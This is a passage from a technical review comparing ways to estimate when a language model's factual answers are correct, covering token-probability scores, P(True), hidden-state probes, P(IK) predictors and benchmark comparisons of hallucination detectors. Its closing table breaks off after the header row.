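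Gabriel and Wang compared this score with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that mean the same as the main answer. They used 1,000 questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, and another language model graded the answers. The last column of the table is the AUROC of first-token confidence plus the gain they reported from combining the two scores.

| Questions | Model | First-token AUROC | Semantic agreement AUROC | Correlation between the two | AUROC of both combined |
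|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.76 | 0.904 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.59 | 0.851 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.75 | 0.907 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.74 | 0.813 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.54 | 0.772 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.67 | 0.796 |

First-token confidence had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement. The difference was statistically significant in only three of the six rows, so Gabriel and Wang describe the two as roughly equal. That is still a good result for first-token confidence, which requires about one eleventh as much generation.

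Combining the scores raised the AUROC by an average of 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. Gabriel and Wang conclude that the first token already captures most of what semantic agreement measures. This seems right for Llama and Qwen, but less so for Mistral on TriviaQA, where the gain was 0.045. For someone who already has the ten samples, adding first-token confidence would raise the AUROC by about 0.05 on average and take almost no extra computation.

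Wrong answers tended to be longer, so the score could simply reflect answer length. Its correlation with length ranged from −0.11 to −0.25. To control for correctness, Gabriel and Wang removed the part of each variable that depended on whether the answer was right, then correlated what remained. On PopQA, the correlation fell to nearly zero (−0.02 to −0.04). On TriviaQA, it stayed at −0.18 for Llama and −0.17 for Mistral, so length still has some influence there.

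The first token's score can also be misleading. It may be high even when the model's probability is split between "John Adams" and "John Quincy Adams", because both begin with "John". If the probability is instead split between "Washington" and "George Washington", the score may be low even though both answers name the same person. The study did not test sequence probability or P(True), so it doesn't show that the first token's score is better than other scores from a single answer.

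### P(True)

P(True) avoids the problem of different wordings by turning the judgement into a choice between two fixed options. It takes three steps:

1. Ask the question and record the model's answer.
2. Write a new prompt with the question and the proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and stop where the model has to choose.
3. Read the probability of the option for "True".

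If "True" has a probability of 0.72 and "False" has 0.08, P(True) is 0.72, or 0.9 after rescaling the two to add up to 1. The extra call is short because the model doesn't have to write out a judgement.

The method comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. At Anthropic, they tested four models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters that had only been pretrained. They first replaced one option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", which reduced accuracy and worsened calibration. They then asked the models to judge one proposed answer at a time. When the proposed answers came from existing multiple-choice sets and half were right, the largest model was well calibrated except near probabilities of 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

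Judging their own answers was harder for the models. Kadavath and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, missing words in stories, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming. Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5, although it still separated right answers from wrong ones. Adding examples improved calibration more than AUROC. With the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

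Judging its own answers is difficult for a model, probably in part because it rates its own wrong answers as plausible. Consistent with this, models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models.

Kadavath and colleagues got better results on short answers by showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them, but this helped less with long answers. It also requires the extra computation of sampling and lets the model take agreement among the samples into account, so the score is no longer independent of that agreement. Published figures for P(True) can refer to the version with samples or the one without. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) used samples and graded examples, whereas Chauhan and colleagues used only the question and the answer.

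### Probes on a finished answer

Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, each of which produces a hidden state of 4,096 numbers for every token. A probe on a generated answer usually uses the hidden state at the answer's last token, by which point the model has processed the whole answer.

The token at which a score is read can matter because some errors begin in the middle of an answer. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a model that starts a sentence by placing the town of Tiztoutine in "the republic of". The town is in Morocco, which is a kingdom, so the model can no longer finish the sentence correctly and writes "Niger". A score from the first token would come too early to detect the error.

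To train a probe, a developer has the model answer many questions, stores the hidden state for each answer and grades the answers. The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

P(answer is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_dh_d + b

Here h₁ to h_d are the numbers in the hidden state, and training adjusts the weights w₁ to w_d and the constant b. The developer usually repeats this training for several layers and keeps the best one. *LUMOS* (2026) chooses the layer on separate development data so that the choice doesn't inflate the final result.

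Azaria and Mitchell trained a probe called SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), a small neural network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. They built a set of 6,084 true and false statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They trained the probe on five of these topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning facts about the test topic.

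With OPT-6.7B, average accuracy was 65% at layer 16, 71% at layer 20 and 64% at the final layer (32). Azaria and Mitchell had expected the last layer to focus on the next token and the early layers on low-level features of the text. At layer 20, accuracy was 81% for cities and companies but only 61% for animals and 62% for chemical elements. Average accuracy was higher with Llama 2 7B, at 83%.

A classifier of the same design, trained on the hidden states of the older model BERT, reached only 54% accuracy. The wording of the statements alone was therefore a poor guide to whether they were true. OPT also did barely better than chance when Azaria and Mitchell gave it a few labelled examples and asked it to judge the statements.

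Most of the statements used to train SAPLMA came from tables, and the false ones used a value from another row, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. Such errors may be easier to detect than a model's own plausible errors. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) later tested SAPLMA and other probes on reworded statements and concluded that the representations of truth in hidden states "rely on superficial resemblance". A probe that works on one style of statement may therefore fail on another.

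### Probes trained on semantic entropy

Training a probe on correctness requires graded answers. Kossen and colleagues avoided the grading by training probes to predict semantic entropy instead. For each question, they generated one main answer and stored its hidden state, then drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and computed the count-only form of semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups at a threshold and trained a logistic regression to predict the group from the hidden state.

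The threshold splits the entropies into two groups so as to minimise the sum of squared distances between each entropy and its group's average. For entropies of 0, 0, 0.3, 1.6 and 2.0, it falls between 0.3 and 1.6. Once trained, the probe needs only the main answer. Kossen and colleagues also tested a version that uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model has written anything.

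The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.95 in the later layers. To check that the probes did not rely on accidental features of the questions, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B the supporting passages for TriviaQA, which they normally leave out. Accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had been trained without the passages.

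The probes can still learn shortcuts. On biomedical questions, they did well even in early layers, probably because many of these questions have yes-or-no answers, so a probe can predict low entropy just by recognising the format.

### How well probes carry over to new questions

Kossen and colleagues compared their probes with ones trained to predict correctness, using TriviaQA, NQ-Open, the biomedical questions and a reading-comprehension set without its passages. When the training and test questions came from the same set, both kinds of probe detected wrong answers about equally well. The average difference in AUROC was between −0.020 and 0.028, depending on the model and answer length.

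On question sets not used in training, the entropy probes did better. Their average AUROC was 0.077 to 0.105 higher for short answers across four models. For full-sentence answers, it was 0.022 higher with Llama 2 70B and 0.062 higher with Llama 3 70B. The short answers were graded by word overlap, which can distort AUROC, but the entropy probes also did better on the longer answers, which GPT-4 graded. Semantic entropy computed from ten sampled answers still did better than either kind of probe.

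Kossen and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that a correctness probe may learn which subjects in the training set the model does badly on, which does not help with other subjects. The second is that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, so the model's hidden states may represent it more directly than they represent agreement with an answer key. The probes predicted entropy more accurately than they predicted correctness, which supports the second explanation.

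The training target also determines which errors a probe can learn to find. If a model gives the same wrong answer in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, and a probe trained on entropy learns to treat the answer as reliable. A probe trained on correctness can learn to identify that answer as wrong, provided the hidden state contains something that distinguishes it from a correct one. Correctness is therefore probably the better target for a developer who has graded questions similar to those users will ask. Entropy is better when the questions are unpredictable or there is no answer key.

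### What instruction tuning does to token probabilities

Instruction tuning trains a pretrained model to follow requests. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) measured its effect by comparing pretrained, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and the probability of that letter was the confidence score.

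Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option for almost every question, whether or not they were right. Mistral's models were the main exception. Among reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral had probabilities as concentrated as those of instruction-tuned models, while the probabilities in DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 stayed more spread out. Müller and colleagues observed that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 weighed several options in their reasoning, while gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one early, but they could not test what caused the difference because the providers do not disclose their training in enough detail.

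The ECE can miss this concentration, because it is close to zero whenever a model's nearly constant confidence happens to match its accuracy.

P(True) had the same problem in longer answers to science and mathematics questions. Many models gave almost every answer a value close to 1, with no meaningful relation to correctness. A score that multiplied together the confidence values of all the tokens fell towards zero for both right and wrong answers. Responses averaged 286 tokens on the dataset where they were shortest, and even if every token has a value of 0.99, the product over 286 tokens is only 0.06.

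How well the scores can be corrected afterwards depends on how much they still vary. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three sets of questions. With two options, that temperature turns 0.9 into 0.71, 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.999 into 0.94. But no temperature can separate scores that a provider has already rounded to 1.

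The results from Müller and colleagues are mainly about calibration, so they don't establish how well token probabilities rank answers to factual recall questions. Gabriel and Wang tested only instruction-tuned models, and first-token scores still ranked answers well. Results for commercial models are mixed. Chauhan and colleagues found that sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.81 for GPT-4o on SimpleQA but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One possible reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason before it answers. Once a name appears in the reasoning as the conclusion, the final answer only repeats it, so the answer's tokens will be highly probable even if the name was a guess.

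## Predicting whether the model knows before it answers

Most of the scores described so far require at least one generated answer. A predictor that uses only the question takes less computation, because the model has to process the question anyway. Its estimate also comes early enough for a system to choose whether to answer directly, search, reason for longer or pass the question to a larger model. *The LLM Already Knows* (2025) describes one such system, which estimates difficulty from the model's hidden state at the end of the question. The model answers easy questions directly, but for hard ones it writes several chains of reasoning and keeps the one with the highest P(True).

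A score based on the question alone is the same for every answer the model gives, so if the model gets a question right in half of its samples, the score can't be used to tell which samples are correct.

### Training a predictor of P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues defined P(IK) as the probability that a model answers a question correctly when sampling at a temperature of 1. To make training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and graded them. If 20 were right, they put the question into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". They then added an extra output to the model, called a value head, which gives a number p at the last token of the question, and trained it together with the rest of the model. For this question, training minimises

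loss = −(20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p))

If 20 of the model's 30 answers to a question are right, the loss is lowest at p = 20/30, so the model learns to predict the share of its answers that are right. Lucky guesses therefore count as knowledge. The researcher Owain Evans gave the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model could get right about 75% of the time by picking at random.

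The table shows AUROCs for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters. A question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only | Trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing words in stories | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
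| Mathematical word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

On TriviaQA, the predictor ranked questions well and was well calibrated. On other tasks, the version trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident, even where it ranked questions well. For arithmetic, its Brier score was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after training on all four tasks. On the stories, it gave low scores to nearly everything.

The predictor was trained on questions without accompanying articles, but its P(IK) also rose when the prompt included a relevant one. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was added to the prompt.

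### Asking the model without training it

Training a predictor requires thousands of graded answers. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* avoids this by asking the model a yes-or-no question, whether it can answer the query accurately, and reading the probability it assigns to "Yes". The model doesn't have to generate anything.

The paper's main method, Internal Confidence, calculates this probability from the hidden states at every layer and at several of the last tokens, then takes a weighted average. The weights are proportional to e^(−d²), where d is the distance from the last layer or the last token. The last layer therefore gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and the one before that 1%.

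The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Model | P(Yes), TriviaQA | Internal Confidence, TriviaQA | P(Yes), SciQ | Internal Confidence, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 0.649 | 0.647 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.554 | 0.687 | 0.584 | 0.581 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.678 | 0.719 | 0.600 | 0.626 |

Averaging helped Llama a lot on TriviaQA but made little difference in most of the other tests. All the AUROCs are well below the 0.864 that Kadavath and colleagues got on TriviaQA with a trained predictor, although the models and grading differ. The grader here was ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3, which tends to mark long answers as wrong. Calibration was also poor for the two larger models on TriviaQA, with an ECE of about 0.26.

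The main advantage is speed. On mathematical word problems, Internal Confidence took 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen2.5-14B, while eight methods that score a generated answer took between 10 and 181 seconds. Its AUROC was 0.668, close to the best of the eight (0.685). The time saved should be much smaller on factual questions, which have short answers, and according to the paper, the method generally performs worse than scores based on answers.

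### Mapping where a model's knowledge ends

Researchers have also tried to find the knowledge boundary by generating new questions. In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, Wang and Lu (2026) used GLM-4-9B to question three smaller and older models. They calculated the entropy of each reply from its token probabilities and gave GLM-4-9B a reward equal to the change in entropy since the previous reply. This trained it to look for questions where the other model's confidence changed sharply. They classed a question as within the model's knowledge if the entropy was at most 40 and as beyond it if the entropy was at least 170. Only about 20% of more than 2,000 replies fell in between.

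This clean split probably reflects the kind of question more than what the models know. The examples beyond the boundary include "Are there limits to human creativity?", which has no short factual answer for any model to learn. Reply length probably matters too. The entropy of a single choice among 32,000 tokens can't exceed ln 32,000, or 10.4 nats, so values like 170 must be totals over many tokens. Longer replies tend to have higher totals.

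The examples within the boundary have a different problem, because low entropy doesn't show that an answer is right. One asks which treaty ended "the Russo-Persian War", but there were several such wars, and they ended with different treaties.

In *Deep Learning-based Method for Expressing Knowledge Boundary of Black-Box LLM*, Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted questions into known, half-known and unknown for LLMs they treated as black boxes. They trained a small separate model on the question, the LLM's answer and the answer's token probability p, so the method works only after the LLM has answered. The training target was p if the answer was right and 1 − p if it was wrong. For an answer with a probability of 0.95, the target is 0.95 if it is right and 0.05 if it is wrong. For an answer with a probability of 0.6, the target is 0.6 or 0.4, which is near the middle in both cases.

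They grouped the targets into ten equal ranges and called a range known if over 90% of its answers were right, unknown if under 20% were, and half-known otherwise. "Unknown" therefore mostly means confidently wrong, and an uncertain guess usually counts as half-known.

On Chinese medical exam questions, the method's F1 score, averaged over the three classes, was 0.67 to 0.70 for three models, compared with 0.62 to 0.65 for thresholds on token probability. The gain was larger on financial exam questions. But 41 to 68% of the answers it classed as unknown were right, so rejecting them would discard many good answers. Sheng and colleagues attribute this to having few such training examples. When they replaced token probabilities with the model's stated confidence, which any closed model can provide, F1 ranged from 0.53 to 0.70 across both exams.

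### The model's knowledge or the question's wording

A predictor can do well without detecting anything about a particular model's knowledge. If nearly every model fails on questions about minor officials, a predictor can learn to give a low score whenever the question mentions one. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) therefore separates how difficult a question is for people from how often a given model gets it right.

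*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* proposes subtracting the part that the question alone can explain:

contribution of the model's own state ≈ performance using everything − performance using the question alone

If a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 and a classifier that sees only the question has 0.80, the difference attributable to the model's own state is 0.05. The paper lists several shortcuts that raise the classifier's score. A model may be better at science than at history, and yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. Faulty answer keys can also make errors predictable. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers are marked wrong, and the classifier learns to predict errors on similar questions.

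Kadavath and colleagues tested for this by training P(IK) predictors from two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different pretraining text. They then looked at the questions that only one model got right.

| Questions | Mean P(IK) from A | Mean P(IK) from B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

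Predictors A and B each had a higher average on the questions their own model got right. If they had learned only general difficulty, their averages should have been about the same in each row. But the difference was only 0.05 to 0.07, and a perfect predictor would show a very large gap.

They also trained models A and B to predict each other's knowledge. Predictors of A's knowledge had an AUROC of 0.863 whether they started from A or from B. For B's knowledge, predictors that started from B scored 0.872 and those that started from A scored 0.846. Most of what these predictors learned was therefore not specific to one model.

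Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether predictors carry over to other factual questions. For each of six open models, they averaged the hidden states at the end of the TriviaQA questions the model got right and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. A new question's score is how far its hidden state lies along the resulting direction. For comparison, they trained classifiers on OpenAI embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and contain no information about the model being tested.

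On TriviaQA, a classifier using the embeddings did slightly better than the probe. On new kinds of question, the probe beat the best alternative for each model, with an AUROC higher by 0.10 to 0.22 on birth years, 0.05 to 0.18 on the countries of cities, and 0.04 to 0.15 on Olympic medals. It failed on mathematical word problems. The probe was already reliable with 160 training examples. When models replied "I don't know" without being told they could, the probe's score tended to be low.

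These results suggest that the hidden states contain something useful that the embeddings lack. It could be the model's own knowledge or a better measure of how obscure a subject is. Testing probes on a different model's hidden states, much as Kadavath and colleagues swapped their starting models, would help distinguish the two.

In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) tested five Qwen2.5 models on PopQA, SimpleQA and mathematics, with 500 questions for each combination of model and question set. For each question, they sampled ten answers, calculated the semantic entropy, and labelled the question inconsistent if its entropy was above the median. They then used probes to predict this label, which reflects disagreement among the samples rather than correctness, from the hidden state at the end of the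 prompt.

Ghosh and colleagues probed the hidden states at 21 depths and looked for the first depth at which the probe's AUROC was at least 0.65 and remained so at the next. On average, this was 7% of the way through the network for factual recall and 28% for mathematics. In 9 of the 11 factual-recall cases, the probe at this depth did not beat a classifier based on weighted word counts from the prompt, so the early signal may not mean that models recognise gaps in their knowledge almost immediately.

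The table shows AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model.

| Questions | First informative layer | Word counts | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, most popular fifth | 0.796 | 0.838 | 0.879 |
| PopQA, least popular fifth | 0.697 | 0.788 | 0.863 |
| SimpleQA | 0.729 | 0.802 | 0.853 |

Word counts may do so well because a question's wording often shows how many answers are plausible. For example, guesses about which sport someone plays should agree more often than guesses about who directed a film.

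Later layers did better. Over the 11 cases, the best layer had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for word counts. This gap probably overstates the probes' advantage, because Ghosh and colleagues kept only cases where some layer beat the word counts, and the figures come from the best of 21 depths on about 100 questions. The later layers may well add real information about the model, but much less than an AUROC of 0.88 alone suggests.

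### Popular subjects

The popularity of a subject is another predictor that requires no access to the model. Models know more about popular subjects, as shown by older models' low accuracy on PopQA's questions about the least popular ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested newer models on 600 subjects in three groups, using the number of Wikidata statements about each subject to gauge its popularity. It measured recall, the share of the reference facts that a model produced, and precision, the share of the model's statements that were right.

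| Model | Recall, least to most popular | Precision, least to most popular |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.242, 0.285, 0.387 | 0.757, 0.745, 0.792 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.264, 0.277, 0.362 | 0.512, 0.510, 0.630 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.075, 0.059, 0.081 | 0.511, 0.533, 0.542 |

For GPT-5.4, popularity was a much better predictor of how much the model could produce than of how reliable its statements were. For Llama 4 Scout, popularity made little difference to either.

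A popular name in an answer can be a sign that the answer is wrong. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) sorted answers to multiple-choice questions into three groups by the popularity of the chosen option. Average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59 in all three groups, but accuracy fell from 0.45 for the least popular choices to 0.03 for the most popular. The drop is probably this large because the questions used famous names as wrong options. When the right answer was "none of the above", models chose it 11% of the time and the most popular name 34% of the time.

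### Facts that every model lacks

If models mostly lack the same facts, a predictor can learn much about one model from another. Aijaz and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-4-12B, Gemma-4-31B, Qwen3.6-35B and gpt-oss-120B, using their 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia. A separate language model wrote an Arabic and an English question for each fact.

The share of facts that a model lacked ranged from 67% for gpt-oss-120B in English to 93% for Llama in Arabic. Even among the 10% of facts with the most page views, every model lacked at least 58%. Larger models also lacked most of the facts. Gemma-4-31B knew about twice as many facts in Arabic as Gemma-4-12B (12.9% compared with 6.5%), but it still lacked 83%. The smaller model lacked 98% of the facts that the larger one lacked.

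In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz and colleagues measured how much the gaps in two models' knowledge overlap by dividing the number of facts that both models lack by the number that at least one lacks. For models from different families, this ratio was between 0.75 and 0.91. The same ratio for facts that the models knew was only 0.16 to 0.61.

The title is a little misleading, because large sets overlap a lot by chance. Suppose two models each independently lack 80 of 100 facts. On average, both would lack 64 and at least one would lack 96, giving an overlap of 64/96, or 0.67. The overlap between the 20 facts that each knows would be only 4/36, or 0.11. In Arabic, the models shared more of their knowledge than their ignorance, relative to chance. The measured overlap was 5 to 12 times the chance level for known facts and 1.1 to 1.6 times for unknown ones.

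The absolute overlap between the facts that different models don't know still matters in practice. When Aijaz and colleagues used one model's list of unknown facts to flag another's, 76 to 99% of the flags were right, which was 4 to 22 percentage points better than flagging every fact. Part of the overlap may come from grading, since an answer key that omits a correct spelling counts against every model. The grader's error rate was 5 to 13%, and most errors were right answers marked wrong.

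Flagging a fact as unknown when a single sampled answer was wrong had a precision of 91 to 97%. This method requires an answer key, so it can quickly label a fixed set of facts but can't detect unknown facts when the model is in use. For Gemma-4-12B, drawing more samples only where the first answer was right would cut the labelling time from about 39 hours to 7 on a machine with eight GPUs.

A trained probe can be used on new questions. Aijaz and colleagues trained probes on the hidden state before the answer and got AUROCs of 0.953 for Llama, 0.923 for Gemma-4-12B and 0.890 for Gemma-4-31B. The task was easier than it would be in practice because they compared known facts only with facts the model got wrong in all eight samples.

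They also checked for shortcuts. Question length alone had an AUROC of at most 0.58 and popularity at most 0.60, so neither explains the result. A probe on the model's input layer performed at chance, but this does little to rule out an effect of wording, because the last token of a chat prompt is normally the same for every question. They did not report a word-count classifier like the one Ghosh and colleagues used, so some of the probes' success could still come from the subject or phrasing of the questions.

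### Reasoning about unknown facts

Aijaz and colleagues measured whether longer reasoning helps with facts a model doesn't know. Turning reasoning on raised the share of facts Gemma-4-12B knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. In Arabic, it used an average of 1,062 reasoning tokens on unknown facts and 561 on known ones. gpt-oss-120B averaged 412 and 210, while Qwen3.6 used about the same number on both.

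At least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens spent on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. This share is high largely by definition, since a fact counts as unknown only if fewer than a quarter of the answers are right. A better test is to have the same model reason for longer. Aijaz and colleagues did this by running gpt-oss-120B at three effort settings on about 150,000 facts.

| Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Known in Arabic | Known in English |
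|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 73 | 11.5% | 21.2% |
| Medium | 359 | 14.6% | 23.2% |
| High | 1,420 | 16.1% | 22.9% |

Raising effort from low to medium helped somewhat, but raising it from medium to high used about four times as many tokens for very little gain. At high effort, nearly half of the samples ran out of tokens while the model was still reasoning. The analysis left out about 16% of the questions for this reason, which may make the high-effort results look better than they should.

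The gains are much smaller than those Calderon and colleagues found for facts that models had stored but could not at first recall. Most of the Arabic facts may never have been stored, although a fact's absence from eight samples does not prove that it wasn't.

Aijaz and colleagues then simulated a system that samples one answer and gives a final answer only if the first is correct. For Gemma-4-12B in Arabic, this cut wrong answers from 90.3% of questions to 1.6%, while right answers fell from 8.5% to 6.9%. But checking the first answer requires the answer key, so the simulation shows what a nearly ideal predictor could achieve. A real system would rely on a probe or another score, and would let more wrong answers through or reject more right ones.

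## How the signals compare on the same questions

Results for different confidence scores are hard to compare across studies because the models, questions, prompts and graders differ. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) cites one study in which stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities, and others that suggest the opposite. A fair comparison requires computing every score on the same answers.

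In an early comparison published with SimpleQA in 2024, Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to state their confidence as a percentage, and separately asked each question 100 times to see how often the same answer came back. Accuracy rose with both measures. The models consistently overstated their confidence, but for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy. Those models are long out of date, and the comparison tested calibration rather than how well each measure ranks answers.

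### Sixteen detectors on open models

In OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets, and all the detectors scored the same responses from each model. The sampling methods used the same five samples per question, drawn at a temperature of 1. For stated confidence, the model was given its own answer in a second turn and replied with only a number from 0 to 1. For self-evaluation, which is similar to P(True), the model judged its answer and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

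The table shows average AUROCs over the eight question-answering sets. The SelfCheckGPT variant used here checks whether the samples contradict the main answer, and SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's probe.

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.630 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.644 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.698 | 0.737 | 0.626 | 0.629 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.660 | 0.625 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
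| Perplexity | 0.712 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.672 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.685 | 0.716 | 0.769 | 0.739 |
| SAPLMA | 0.760 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0.740 |

SelfCheckGPT beat stated confidence on the Llama models and roughly matched it on the Qwen models. Perplexity, which needs no extra generation, beat both on all four models.

These averages are a poor guide to factual recall. Two of the eight sets are multiple-choice and four supply a passage or a conversation, which leaves only TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Some of the results are also very noisy. Every AUROC for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests that the test had only 64 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. Self-evaluation's AUROC of 0.969 on that set still has a one-eighth weight in its average.

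The results for TriviaQA alone are clearer. This table adds Llama-3.3-70B, which Li and colleagues tested on seven of the datasets.

| Score | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.743 | 0.826 | 0.804 | 0.577 | 0.637 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.845 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 0.836 | 0.826 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.791 | 0.709 | 0.702 | 0.715 | 0.714 |
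| Perplexity | 0.831 | 0.910 | 0.788 | 0.757 | 0.780 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.762 | 0.878 | 0.858 | 0.781 | 0.861 |
| SAPLMA | 0.827 | 0.917 | 0.871 | 0.854 | 0.866 |

On the four smaller models, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.09 to 0.26 higher than stated confidence. These gaps are too large to come from chance in the choice of test questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, the 95% confidence intervals are 0.723 to 0.763 for stated confidence and 0.829 to 0.863 for SelfCheckGPT.

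The order reversed on the 70-billion-parameter model, where stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.804 and the best score based on repeated sampling, a SelfCheckGPT variant, had 0.760. Stated confidence also beat this variant on all six other datasets tested with that model. Li and colleagues conclude that sample agreement is usually more reliable than stated confidence, but their evidence comes mainly from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. A larger model gets fewer trivia questions wrong, so a larger share of its apparent errors may come from faulty reference answers or from mistakes it repeats in every sample.

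The test may also have understated how well stated confidence can work, because it asked for a bare number without reasoning. Reasoning first greatly improved stated confidence in Podolak and Verma's test. Self-evaluation beat stated confidence on TriviaQA with every model, but its replies were also much longer. On other tasks where Li and colleagues measured reply lengths, self-evaluation averaged 68 tokens and stated confidence averaged 3. The extra text may explain some of self-evaluation's lead.

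The probe had a different advantage because it was trained on graded answers from the same dataset as the test questions, while the other scores in the table involved no training. Probes usually do worse on new kinds of questions.

Weak results also need caution. No individual detector in the benchmark's main results has an AUROC below 0.5, although many are close to it. Apparently the evaluation reverses a score when the reverse ranks answers better, so an AUROC of 0.45 would appear as 0.55. Someone without graded answers couldn't know when to reverse a score. The reversal should matter little on TriviaQA, where most results are far above 0.5.

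On TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to elicit common falsehoods, SelfCheckGPT's AUROC was only 0.66 to 0.67 on the four smaller models. The AUROC of stated confidence ranged from 0.59 to 0.71. Llama-3.2-3B, the only model with a published question count, was tested on 154 questions, so small differences between the two methods could be due to chance.

### Why semantic entropy did badly

Semantic entropy performed worse than SelfCheckGPT on TriviaQA with every model, although both used the same five samples. Farquhar and colleagues had found semantic entropy better than the alternatives they tested. Li and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the way they calculated semantic entropy probably contributed.

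They weighted each sample by its probability, apparently without the length adjustment that Farquhar and colleagues had used. The probabilities of whole answers can differ by large factors, so one short or conventionally worded sample can dominate the total. Suppose five samples name five different cities and have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. Counting the samples gives an entropy of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, the maximum. Weighting them by probability gives the first city 87% of the total and an entropy of 0.56 nats. That is close to the 0.50 nats that counting would give if four of the five samples had agreed, even though all five disagree.

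Chauhan and colleagues calculated both forms from ten samples, and their results support this explanation. On SimpleQA, the probability-weighted form had an AUROC 0.05 to 0.07 lower than the count-only form with each of four commercial models. On HotpotQA, the weighted form had an AUROC of 0.50 with all four models, while the count-only form had between 0.65 and 0.69.

The low scores in OpenHalDet are weak evidence against the count-only form because they have other possible causes. Five samples allow fewer distinct values than ten. The description of the grouping step doesn't mention giving the entailment model the question, so some answers with the same meaning may have ended up in different groups. SelfCheckGPT also has the advantage of scoring the particular answer under test.

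### Commercial models on SimpleQA

Chauhan and colleagues tested larger models on 1,000 harder factual questions from SimpleQA and asked for confidence on a six-level scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and on a sample of 400 short answers its grades matched those of two human graders 98.8% and 96.2% of the time. The table shows accuracy in the first row and AUROCs below it.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
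|---|---|---|---|---|
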